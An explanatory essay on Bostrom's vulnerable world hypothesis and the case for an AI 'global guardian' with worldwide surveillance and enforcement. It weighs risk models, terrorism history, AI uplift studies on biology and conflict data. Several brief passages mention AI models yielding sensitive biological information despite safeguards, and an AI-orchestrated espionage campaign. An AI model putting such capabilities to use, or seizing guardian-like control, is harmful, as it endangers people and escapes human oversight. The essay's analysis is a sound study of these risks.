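# The vulnerable world argument for an AI global guardian

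## What is the vulnerable world argument?

The vulnerable world argument begins with the possibility that some future technology will let a handful of people, or a few frightened states, devastate civilization. It concludes that only an authority able to monitor and enforce worldwide could reliably prevent this. Its strongest form adds that artificial intelligence would have to run that authority. Most of the concepts come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published in *Global Policy*. The part about AI comes from other writers, and some of it predates his paper.

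### Easy nukes

Bostrom's central thought experiment changes one physical fact in a real piece of history. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful nuclear energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction on the way. Building a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that instead anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass.

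In this version, Szilard wants to keep his discovery secret but cannot, because his colleagues will not stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Even if he and Einstein persuaded President Roosevelt, and the United States banned nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, the physicists who lost their jobs would speculate about the reason, and some would guess correctly. Staff would leak the secret, spies would carry it abroad, and foreign scientists would discover it themselves. The government could try to restrict the materials instead, but an industrial society cannot give up metal, and pieces of old glass would remain available for a long time. People would then start destroying cities. Some would be extortionists or nihilists, and others would only want to see what would happen.

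Bostrom sketches two endings. In the milder one, what remains of society lives without electricity or glass and is policed through informants, raids and executions on the spot. In the worse one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb, and the danger returns once the survivors' descendants relearn how to make glass and electric current. The real world avoided both endings because of physical facts that nobody knew in 1933 and no policy could have changed.

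Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning somewhat harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom attributes the lack of a black ball so far to luck rather than care. He uses "technology" broadly, so a scientific idea, an ideology or a way of organizing people could also be a black ball.

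The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. More precisely, it is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. So the hypothesis could be true and civilization could still survive, provided the world order changed in time.

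### The semi-anarchic default condition

Bostrom calls the present world order the "semi-anarchic default condition" and defines it by three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing, which means stopping forbidden acts before they happen. No government can watch and intercept people reliably enough to make breaking the law virtually impossible, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act. Second, the world has limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to make states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake. Third, people and governments have varied motives. Many act largely from self-interest, while a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered badly as a result.

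Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean that no government stands above the states. Bostrom's term also covers states' incomplete control over the people within them. Murder is illegal but still happens, even in well-run countries. A society can live with this because one murderer can kill only so many people. If murderers had much more powerful weapons, the same rate of failure to prevent murder would be unbearable.

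The definition of devastation matters because a society could justify doing more to avoid a worse outcome. Bostrom sets the threshold well short of extinction. An event counts if it does as much harm as killing 15 per cent of the world's people, or as cutting world GDP by more than half for over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people and, as a share of humanity, more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression, for comparison, cut world output by an estimated 15 per cent or less. Bostrom chose the lower threshold on the reasonable guess that even people who deeply distrust surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the destruction of whole regions.

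### Four types of vulnerability

A Type-1 vulnerability arises when mass destruction becomes easy enough for individuals or small groups to cause. The model case is "easy nukes." A more destructive technology can create this vulnerability even if it is harder to use. Bostrom argues that if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, one success anywhere would be enough, and he expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years.

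The argument depends on many people being able to cause a catastrophe. If each of *N* capable people has an independent chance *p* of trying to do so, the chance that at least one of them tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in a million, this chance is about 63 per cent for a million capable people and more than 99.99 per cent for ten million. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide.

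In a Type-2a vulnerability, the danger comes from powerful actors, usually states, that gain both the means to devastate civilization and an incentive to use them. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". Many nuclear strategists believe that the Cold War grew more stable by the mid-1960s because each superpower could retaliate after an attack, notably with submarines that the enemy could not find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, only the side that struck first would have come through more or less intact. Fear that the other was about to strike would then have given each government a reason to attack, even if neither wanted to destroy the other. In a footnote, Bostrom adds a case that could arise in reality, a race to build superintelligent AI in which the leading developer must either launch an unsafe system or lose its lead to someone more reckless.

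In a type-2b vulnerability, very many actors, none of whom needs to be powerful, each have an incentive to do slight harm, and the harm adds up to devastation. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive than it really is and emissions lead to a rise of 15 or 20 °C instead of about 3. Every driver would have a reason to keep driving, since no single driver could cause that rise. Bostrom suspects that a private gain worth less than 1 per cent of annual income might tempt half of humanity into a ruinous habit.

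Type-0 covers accidents, where a technology carries a hidden risk that nobody intends to run. An example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly turns the Earth into "strange matter". The estimated chance of this is negligible, but the analysis could be mistaken. Before the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, but they got 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing. Bostrom limits Type-0 to cases where the people involved would have gone ahead even if they had been well coordinated, because they believed the benefits outweighed the harms. If rivalry leads them to take a gamble knowingly, the case belongs under Type-2a.

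### Four responses

The hypothesis assumes continued invention, diverse motives, weak policing and weak global governance. One might try to change any of these, but Bostrom thinks that only stronger policing and stronger global governance could give general protection.

He defines technology so broadly that stopping invention would mean ending almost all creative work everywhere, which he regards as a catastrophe in its own right. He is more favourable to differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that protection arrives first. For instance, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. This approach requires some idea in advance of which technologies will be dangerous, and it only delays the danger where destruction stays easier than defence.

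Changing people's motives achieves less than one might expect. If a weapon lets one person end civilization, shrinking the apocalyptic residual helps only if nobody is left in it. Across all Type-1 cases, Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. This is because no one knows how destructive the technology will be, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, each about equally likely. Halving the residual shrinks it by 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the uncertainty spans three to six orders, that would prevent devastation in between a twentieth and a tenth of cases. Changing the motives of states is more promising because there are so few of them. The ability to launch a safe first strike would be far less alarming between two countries that regarded each other as Finland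 and Sweden do.

Bostrom argues that each narrower measure covers only special cases and may not last. Secrecy fails if others can rediscover the idea, control of materials fails if the ingredients are as common as glass, and deterrence fails against people who accept punishment. He still recommends several such measures as first steps, including background checks in some biological laboratories and a rule that only a few closely monitored providers may synthesize DNA.

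That leaves policing and governance, which address different vulnerabilities. Extremely effective preventive policing is the remedy for Type-1, because a state that can see someone preparing an attack can step in. Bostrom illustrates this with a scheme in which everyone wears a camera and microphone. Policing does little about a safe first strike, where the state itself is the danger. It might even increase that danger, since the bloodiest wars between states relied on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people.

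Type-2a vulnerabilities call for global governance, meaning an institution that can order every state to give up the weapon and inspect to make sure they have. Type-2b vulnerabilities usually do too. In the warming example, emissions build up slowly and a few cheats do little damage, so penalties after the fact are enough, but something has to make every state impose them.

Some cases need both policing to stop individuals and global governance to compel reluctant states to do that policing. If one person could release a pathogen that would kill billions, every state would have to police its population with near-perfect reliability. A single state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would leave the whole world exposed. Bostrom compares such a state, however admirable otherwise, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

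He concludes that the two combined could let the world stabilize "most vulnerabilities". He is right to say "most", because even well-coordinated actors would, by definition, cause a Type-0 accident unknowingly. A world authority that shared the scientists' mistake would approve the experiment.

### Singletons and guardians

Bostrom (2005) had already named the kind of world order that could govern so effectively. *What is a Singleton?* defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that no rival could thwart. It could even be a moral code, if everyone followed it and enforced it on everyone else.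 Bostrom wanted one word for all of these because each could solve global coordination problems. A singleton can also be diverse internally, as a liberal democracy is.

In *How vulnerable is the world?*, a 2021 essay for general readers, Bostrom and van der Merwe equate effective global governance with a singleton. They say this could be a world government, a sufficiently powerful hegemon, or a very robust system of cooperation between states, and they take no position on which is best.

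A global guardian is any authority, human or AI, that can prevent catastrophic acts anywhere in the world. A singleton that kept the peace among states but did not monitor individuals would not be a global guardian, because it could not prevent attacks with easy nukes. An AI guardian is a global guardian in which AI does most of the monitoring, deciding and enforcing. Bostrom's 2019 scheme allows a looser arrangement than a single guardian, since it assigns the policing to states and uses global governance only to ensure that they do it.

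### The argument in six premises

Put together from its several authors, the full argument runs as follows.

- P1. If technological development continues, it will probably produce a technology that makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely under the present world order.
- P2. Existing institutions will not close the gaps in policing and global governance in time.
- P3. Narrower measures, such as controls on laboratories, materials or information, give only partial protection.
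- P4. An authority with worldwide powers of monitoring and enforcement would protect civilization against most such technologies.
- P5. AI would have to run that authority.
- P6. The risks that such an AI guardian brings are smaller than the risks it removes.

The argument concludes that humanity should build an AI guardian. P4 does not establish this alone, because a guardian could be sufficient for protection without being necessary. The claim that it is necessary rests on P2 and P3, which reject the alternatives. Someone who believes that treaties, laboratory controls and defensive technology could together cover the most likely dangers can therefore accept P1 and P4 and still see no need for a guardian. The argument also needs P6, because without it the argument describes what would work but gives no reason to want it.

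### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom argues for P3 and P4, and for a cautious version of P2. His main evidence for P2 is the nuclear arms race. Both superpowers accepted that the danger was real, the world spent well over ten trillion dollars on the weapons, and decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He also doubts there would be time to build new institutions after a black ball came into view. He concedes in a footnote that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, dealt successfully with a global problem.

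P1 is a stronger claim than Bostrom makes. He calls the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, though he adds that it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. In the Gulan Media interview *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, which was online by February 2026, he said that with AI and biotechnology the world was "still at least a little bit off" from being vulnerable in this way.

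The 2019 paper defends a "pro tanto" reason, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh, for stronger surveillance, preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom holds that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, so someone who gives the hypothesis a 10 per cent chance should give the reason about a tenth of the weight that someone certain of it would. The reason supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle the gravest disputes between states, not general control over individuals or states. It does not require the authority to be legitimate. As far as the hypothesis goes, one dominant superpower that could impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency would be enough. Bostrom gives no overall verdict and acknowledges that the paper leaves out most of the case against such powers.

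Readers have often missed the argument's restraint. After Nick Bostrom's TED talk in April 2019, the Oxford student newspaper *Cherwell* ran the headline "Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor". The same article quotes him as saying that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" and only identifies what a general capacity for protection would require.

He also does not argue for rule by AI. In his surveillance scheme, software flags suspicious behaviour and human officers decide how to respond. He came closest to P5 in a 2023 interview with UnHerd, where he said he would like superintelligence to arrive before any radical biotech revolution. He reasoned that if humanity survived the AI, the AI would then "handle the biotech and nanotech risks". This is a view about the best order of inventions. In the same interview, he warned that AI surveillance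 might let a regime become immune to overthrow.

P5 and P6 come from other sources. Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, argues that the spread of destructive power also weakens states' ability to enforce the law, so more state surveillance would not solve the problem. On this view, the only plausible escape is a "supersingleton" under a friendly superintelligence. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, reached a similar conclusion from the premise that humans will become less and less able to monitor dangerous technology themselves. His proposed guardian would be only somewhat smarter than people and would hand over power within 200 years.

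Goertzel is also the clearest source for P6. He grants that the project would carry risks and that its builders might specify the system's goals badly, but insists that it should be judged by whether it is "better than the alternatives". He does not make that comparison in detail, and concludes only that trying to build such a system is "probably a good idea".

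## How likely is it that a few people could devastate civilization?

P1 is the claim that continued invention will probably produce a black ball. Whether it is true for Type-1 vulnerabilities, in which individuals or small groups do the damage, depends on how many people will have the means and how many of those will use them. Nobody has measured either number well, but a simple model shows how much they matter.

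### Counting attempts

The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* gives the chance of at least one attempt in a year, where *N* is the number of people with the means and *p* is each one's yearly chance of trying. If *p* is one in a million and 30,000 people have the means, the chance is about 3 per cent in a single year, but it rises to 26 per cent over ten years and passes 50 per cent after about 23. If 30 million people have the means, the model predicts about 30 attempts a year, and a year without one becomes practically impossible.

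When *p* is this small, the risk depends only on the product of *N* and *p*. If one capable person in a billion tries each year, 30 million capable people pose the same risk as 30,000 would if one in a million tried. "One in a million" is a guess, and if it is a thousand times too high, that error would cancel out a thousandfold spread of the technology. Bostrom's similar figure is for the share of people who belong to the apocalyptic residual, not how often each of them would act.

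| People with the means | Yearly chance that each tries | Chance of an attempt in a year | Chance of a success if 1 attempt in 100 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 in a million | 3% | 0.03% |
| 30 million | 1 in a million | almost 100% | 26% |
| 30 million | 1 in a billion | 3% | 0.03% |

The last column includes the possibility that most attempts fail, which the basic model leaves out. This greatly reduces the chance of disaster when few people have the means, but when 30 million people have them, even a 99 per cent failure rate leaves a one-in-four chance every year.

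Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same model to estimate how long a civilization with advanced biotechnology would last. To get a value for *N*, he searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for papers from 2008 to 2015 on genetic techniques. He found more than 1.5 million author names, about 180,000 of them on five or more papers. He approximates the median survival time, in years, as 0.7 divided by *N* times *p*. For 180,000 people, that is less than four years if *p* is one in a million, and nearly 4,000 years if it is one in a billion. Sotos predicts decades to centuries, even on what he considers optimistic assumptions about motives. But he has no data on motives, he assumes that the first attempt always succeeds, and he concedes that far fewer than 180,000 people actually engineer organisms.

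The model also assumes that people decide independently. Members of a cult act together, so a thousand of them may amount to a single attempt. Imitation would lead to more attempts, since Bostrom expects one successful attack to give many other people the idea. The model also ignores any link between willingness and competence. It assumes that a trained biologist is as likely to want mass murder as anyone else with the means. If long training tends to weed out such people, or gives them more to lose, the true risk is lower.

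However, a disaster could also be accidental. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) argues that if dangerous technologies become widely accessible, error could be an even greater threat than terrorism. Far more people make mistakes than want to destroy the world, so *p* could be much higher for a technology that devastates civilization when someone mishandles it than for one that requires intent.

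### What would halving the attackers achieve?

In the model, halving *p* nearly halves the risk when few people have the means. With 30,000 people, the yearly chance of an attempt falls from 3 per cent to 1.5. With 30 million people, the chance hardly changes, because the expected number of attempts only falls from 30 a year to 15, which would be just as ruinous. Bostrom's estimate of a 5 or 10 per cent cut in risk lies between these cases because nobody knows in advance which the world will face.

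He imagines a technology that lets an average person kill at least a million people. He suggests that the true number might be about equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. This makes the number of willing attackers needed to devastate civilization, *M*, just as uncertain. Suppose that *M* could be anywhere between 1 and 10^*k*, with every order of magnitude equally likely. If the residual contains *R* people with access to the technology, the chance that they are enough is log₁₀(*R*)/*k*. Halving *R* subtracts log₁₀(2)/*k*, or about 0.3/*k*, from that chance, which matches his estimate when *k* is between 3 and 6.

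Strictly, 0.3/*k* is a share of all Type-1 cases, including those that civilization would have survived anyway. As a share of the risk, the reduction is 0.3/log₁₀(*R*), which is about 8 per cent for a residual of 8,000 people, in agreement with Bostrom's estimate, and 30 per cent for a residual of ten. His pessimism about changing motives is therefore reasonable for a technology that anyone can use, but excessive for one that only specialists can handle. Bostrom allows for this, since he thinks that closer screening of laboratory staff could make a real difference during a new technology's first few years, when it might still need rare skills and equipment.

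### Who has wanted mass death?

The clearest example of the apocalyptic residual is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) recounts how its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the group had to bring about the coming apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. After failing to win seats in parliament, the cult turned to violence. It pursued chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a device for causing earthquakes. On 20 March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

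Al-Qaeda also sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks both groups would probably have used them. As far as anyone knows, though, only states have ever possessed nuclear weapons.

People can seek such weapons without wanting to end civilization. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* distinguishes four goals that dangerous people might have: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. Bostrom's threshold for devastation falls well short of extinction, so the group that matters for P1 is larger than the set of people who want everyone dead. It could include attackers with any of these four goals.

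Kallenborn and Ackerman find three kinds of belief that could lead a group to seek destruction on this scale. The first is that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can follow, as Aum believed. The second is that humanity must disappear so that the rest of nature can flourish. A radical environmental group called RISE planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries, while Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", wanted only to destroy industrial society. The third is an extreme form of negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters most. This extreme form could seem to justify ending all human life, but Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no group that has openly adopted it.

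They think it almost certain that, among eight billion people, at least a handful want to exterminate humanity. But acting alone is much harder than acting in a group, and a group needs members who share the motive. People join ordinary terrorist movements through family ties, romance or a taste for excitement, and few of them would go along with a plan to kill everyone. Loners with the motive therefore lack the means, while most organizations that might acquire the means have political goals that would make no sense in a ruined world. Aum had an unusual combination of money, followers and an apocalyptic creed, yet its worst attack fell short of Bostrom's threshold by a factor of many millions.

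Most specialists conclude from this that a few people are unlikely to devastate civilization. Feltes (2021) notes that analysts have traditionally classed terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as "high impact – low probability", because the weapons are hard to acquire. Kallenborn and Ackerman judge the likelihood of terrorism that threatens humanity's existence "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term".

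The record is weaker evidence about the future, because all these groups failed with the technology of their own time. Biology is the main worry because pathogens multiply by themselves, so a small group would not need the industrial base that a nuclear arsenal requires. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe a steady "deskilling" of biotechnology, in which new tools let people with less training do what once took experts in advanced laboratories. Student teams, some from high schools, now enter an annual competition with projects that would have been professional work a few years earlier. Experts disagree about how far this will go. Some point to persistent technical obstacles and to how little anyone understands about how genes interact. In one study, the US National Academies found bottlenecks in creating dangerous pathogens, but expected most or all of them to be overcome in time.

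### Has AI lowered the barriers?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a think-tank study of AI and global security, treats a threat as intent multiplied by capability. Citing the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, it says that AI capabilities are spreading through commercial, academic and open-source channels. It concludes that these capabilities have lowered barriers for criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups. The study draws on workshops with more than 300 people and offers expert judgment rather than measurement. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, funded it. Sotos notes that the US President's science advisers warned in 2016, before today's AI chatbots, that engineered microorganisms might soon have "serious potential for destructive use" by states and by skilled individuals.

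"Uplift" studies measure how much AI helps people by comparing how well they do with and without it. The effect is large on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments work on eight sets of difficult problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some tasks. People who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as people who had only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets for which expert scores existed, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models often did better alone than novices did with them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90 per cent of the participants reported little difficulty in obtaining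 sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

In the laboratory the effect was much smaller. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance alone could easily produce that difference.

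AI did help people get further before they failed. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong technical details, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Since only nine people finished the core tasks, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

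These results suggest that by mid-2025 AI had removed much of the knowledge barrier but little of the practical skill barrier. As a rough illustration, if AI enlarged a pool of 30,000 capable people by a factor of 1.4, the yearly chance of an attempt would rise from 3 per cent to about 4. A factor of 2.62, the top of the plausible range, would raise it to just under 8. Both increases are far smaller than the thousandfold increase that turns a small yearly risk into a certainty. But the trial tested models that are now well over a year old, and AI has advanced a great deal since, so its results cannot set an upper limit on how much the models of late 2026 add.

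Developers have been more cautious than the laboratory result alone suggests. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's own trials found that Claude 4 gave novices notable help with tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. This was one reason the company placed Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter tier of its safety rules. Earlier uplift studies often had only eight to ten participants, so the decision was more a precaution based on thin evidence than a firm estimate of the danger.

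AI has made some cyberattacks easier, but the known cases are a long way from devastating civilization. The Federation of American Scientists says criminals could use AI to automate fraud and break into systems on a larger scale, and cites a November 2025 report by Anthropic on the first reported AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. To kill hundreds of millions of people, hackers would probably have to turn someone else's weapons against the world. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider whether terrorists could trick a state into launching its nuclear weapons, for instance by feeding false signals to an early-warning system. This would need fewer attackers than almost any other route, but it would be very unreliable because it would depend on leaders reacting in just the right way during an international crisis.

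AI could also affect P1 by speeding up invention. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that once AI can replace human researchers, it will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, and lists new weapons of mass destruction among the consequences. In terms of Bostrom's urn, people would draw balls much faster, but their institutions would make decisions no faster than before. The paper predicts that progress will speed up most in fields such as mathematics and computational biology, and less where research depends on slow or expensive experiments. The Hong trial suggests that AI also helped would-be virus makers least with practical work.

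### Is the world really becoming more vulnerable?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the damage small groups can do is growing. His *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018) responds to an early version of Bostrom's paper. Hanson notes that many people in technology believe small groups can do ever more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes, but he had yet to see a data series that showed this for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the futurist Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of weapons' lethality. Lethality had risen faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg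 found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

This is good evidence against the claim that the world has been moving steadily towards a Type-1 vulnerability. It is weaker evidence against P1, because a black ball could appear suddenly. In the easy nukes story, the danger would not have shown up in any trend in the power of individuals before 1933. Hanson's other worry is harder to answer. He fears that policy goes badly when people base it on very unlikely extreme cases, because it is so hard to weigh those that favour more government against those that favour less.

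Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls the optimistic alternative the "Friendly World Hypothesis". On this hypothesis, humanity is extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make its own destruction nearly inevitable, even if the world stays as loosely governed as it is now. Nielsen, a physicist by training, implicitly held this view for most of his life but has come to doubt it. He complains that many technology enthusiasts treat it as obvious without arguing for it. He regards the vulnerable and friendly world hypotheses as ends of a continuum, so a person can reject both.

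Nielsen thinks the existence of "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple ways to cause immense destruction, depends partly on contingent facts about the world. He first thought it depended only on the laws of physics and a civilization's level of technology. Whether a virus causes a pandemic, for example, depends on which antibodies people's immune systems can already make. Fire is much less dangerous in a city that has fire-resistant materials, a fire brigade and building laws. Such facts could also hide a danger. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be almost unknown there, and the inhabitants would have no reason to fear it until they understood a good deal of chemistry. After that, anyone could set the planet's surface alight. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry.

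His point about contingency helps both sides. It means that nobody can infer the danger from the laws of nature alone, but people can change the facts that make a technology dangerous. A technology that is a black ball for one society might be a grey ball for another that had prepared for it.

Nielsen also weakens the common optimistic argument that if a simple recipe for ruin existed, someone or something would have stumbled on it by now. He replies that nature and chance cover only a tiny part of what is possible, while a person who understands the subject can search directly for the dangerous part. For example, people have made nuclear weapons, which billions of years of chance on Earth never produced.

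*Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković's reply for the journal that published Bostrom's paper, objects that the urn image treats invention as essentially random. Real technologies grow out of earlier ones through design and testing, and engineers can explain the reasons for each step. Ćirković therefore wants researchers to map the possible technologies as a "tech tree", like those in strategy games, so that they can find the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. He compares Bostrom to a driver who declares car repair hopeless because a car has tens of thousands of parts, even though a good mechanic understands how they work together.

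Bostrom himself suggests that the balls might have different textures that give a clue to their colour. But a detailed map of the black balls would itself be dangerous. Nielsen warns that merely naming a destructive possibility can be almost enough to bring it about, and that scientists feel a strong pull to prove that such things work. A less detailed map could still help by showing which areas deserve caution, though it would probably miss the worst surprises.

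Ćirković's second point is that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group, so it matters what turns people into members. He argues that totalitarian rule and ideology produce many of them. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. If he is right, *p* can change, and a state that watched everyone to catch attackers might raise it by radicalizing more people. But a novel is weak evidence, and Ćirković does not estimate the size of the effect.

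### Does the evidence support P1?

Bostrom's modest claim that nobody should feel confident the hypothesis is false survives these criticisms. The lack of a trend that Hanson points to does not rule out a sudden jump, and the failures of past terrorists do not show what future terrorists could do with better tools. Confident experts have also been wrong before. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, insisted "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off.

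P1 needs more than this, because it says that a devastating technology will *probably* arrive. Someone who puts the chance at 30 per cent cannot be confident that the hypothesis is false, but still has to reject P1. Doubt about the optimists' case is not evidence that the pessimists are right. Nor is the model's result, which ranges from near safety to near-certain devastation depending on *N* and *p*, and nobody knows those values. Nielsen adds that the hypothesis is not testable in the usual sense, because it concerns all possible future technologies in all the settings in which they might appear. Knowledge can make it more or less plausible, and the history of unsuspected dangers makes it plausible. For Type-1 vulnerabilities, the evidence supports a weaker premise, that there is a serious chance of such a technology, of unknown size.

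The hypothesis also has no time limit. Suppose the chance of drawing a Type-1 black ball were 0.1 per cent each year. The chance would be 63 per cent over a thousand years, so P1 would be true, but only 1 per cent over the next ten years. Kallenborn and Ackerman can therefore be right about the near future even if Bostrom's hypothesis is true. The lack of a time limit makes the case for acting soon much weaker than the case for P1, because a guardian would impose burdens from the day it began to work, perhaps centuries before the danger came.

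## What does the record of war and failed cooperation show?

P2 is the premise that the world cannot rely on its existing institutions to deal with a devastating technology in time. The argument for it is that states have repeatedly failed to solve collective problems easier than those a black ball would create, so they will probably fail at the harder ones too.

Bostrom bases the inference mainly on the superpowers' failure to give up their nuclear weapons, which peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. He calls the optimistic view that the danger was never great enough, and that a worse one would force governments to agree, "rather shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization". His reason is that a worse technology could also give states a stronger reason to cheat or to stay out of an agreement. Talks are also slow, because one reluctant country can delay them for decades, and by the time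 it agrees, another may have changed its mind.

The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen more than 80 per cent from its peak, to roughly 12,000 warheads, though that is still enough to devastate civilization. Disarmament is also not obviously an easy problem. A government that gives up its nuclear weapons is exposed if a rival has hidden a few, so it has a strong reason to keep some. The failure to disarm fully is good evidence that states do badly when they can gain by cheating and a single cheat could be fatal, but it is much weaker evidence about collective problems in general.

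### Has war declined?

P2 would look much weaker if war between states were dying out, but conflicts between states have recently increased. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), the yearly release of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, counted 65 conflicts in 2025 that involved at least one state, the most since its records begin in 1946. Eight of them, also a record, were between states, up from two in 2023. Thirteen conflicts killed at least 1,000 people in battle, the programme's definition of a war. Organized violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people, compared with 187,000 in 2024 according to Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026). Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, uses the same programme's data but puts the 2025 toll above 255,000.

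The record number of conflicts includes small clashes, such as the one between Thailand and Cambodia, because any conflict with at least 25 battle deaths counts. Conflicts involving states killed about 153,000 people in 2025, or roughly 1.9 per 100,000 people worldwide. The yearly rate was almost 30 per 100,000 during the Korean War and almost 300 during the Second World War.

In his 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, the psychologist Steven Pinker cited falling rates of this kind as evidence that violence of every sort, from homicide to war, had declined over the centuries as states and trade grew and people's sympathies widened. His main evidence about war is the absence of war between the great powers since 1945, often called the Long Peace.

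His critics reply that a long peace can happen by luck. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tests a model by Lewis Fry Richardson on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. In this model, a new war is equally likely to begin in any year, and the chance that a war kills *x* people in battle is proportional to *x*^−α. Clauset estimates α at 1.53 for wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths. At that value, wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare. A few enormous wars therefore account for most of the deaths, and long quiet spells between them are normal.

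Clauset called a war large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, which puts it in the top quarter of wars by battle deaths. Large wars began about every 6.2 years from 1823 to 1939, but only every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. To see whether chance alone could produce such a lull, he kept the real starting dates, gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical sizes, and repeated this many times. About 62 per cent of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. He estimated that the peace would have to last about a century beyond 2003 before anyone could be confident that something had changed. If nothing has changed, the chance of another war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43 per cent per century.

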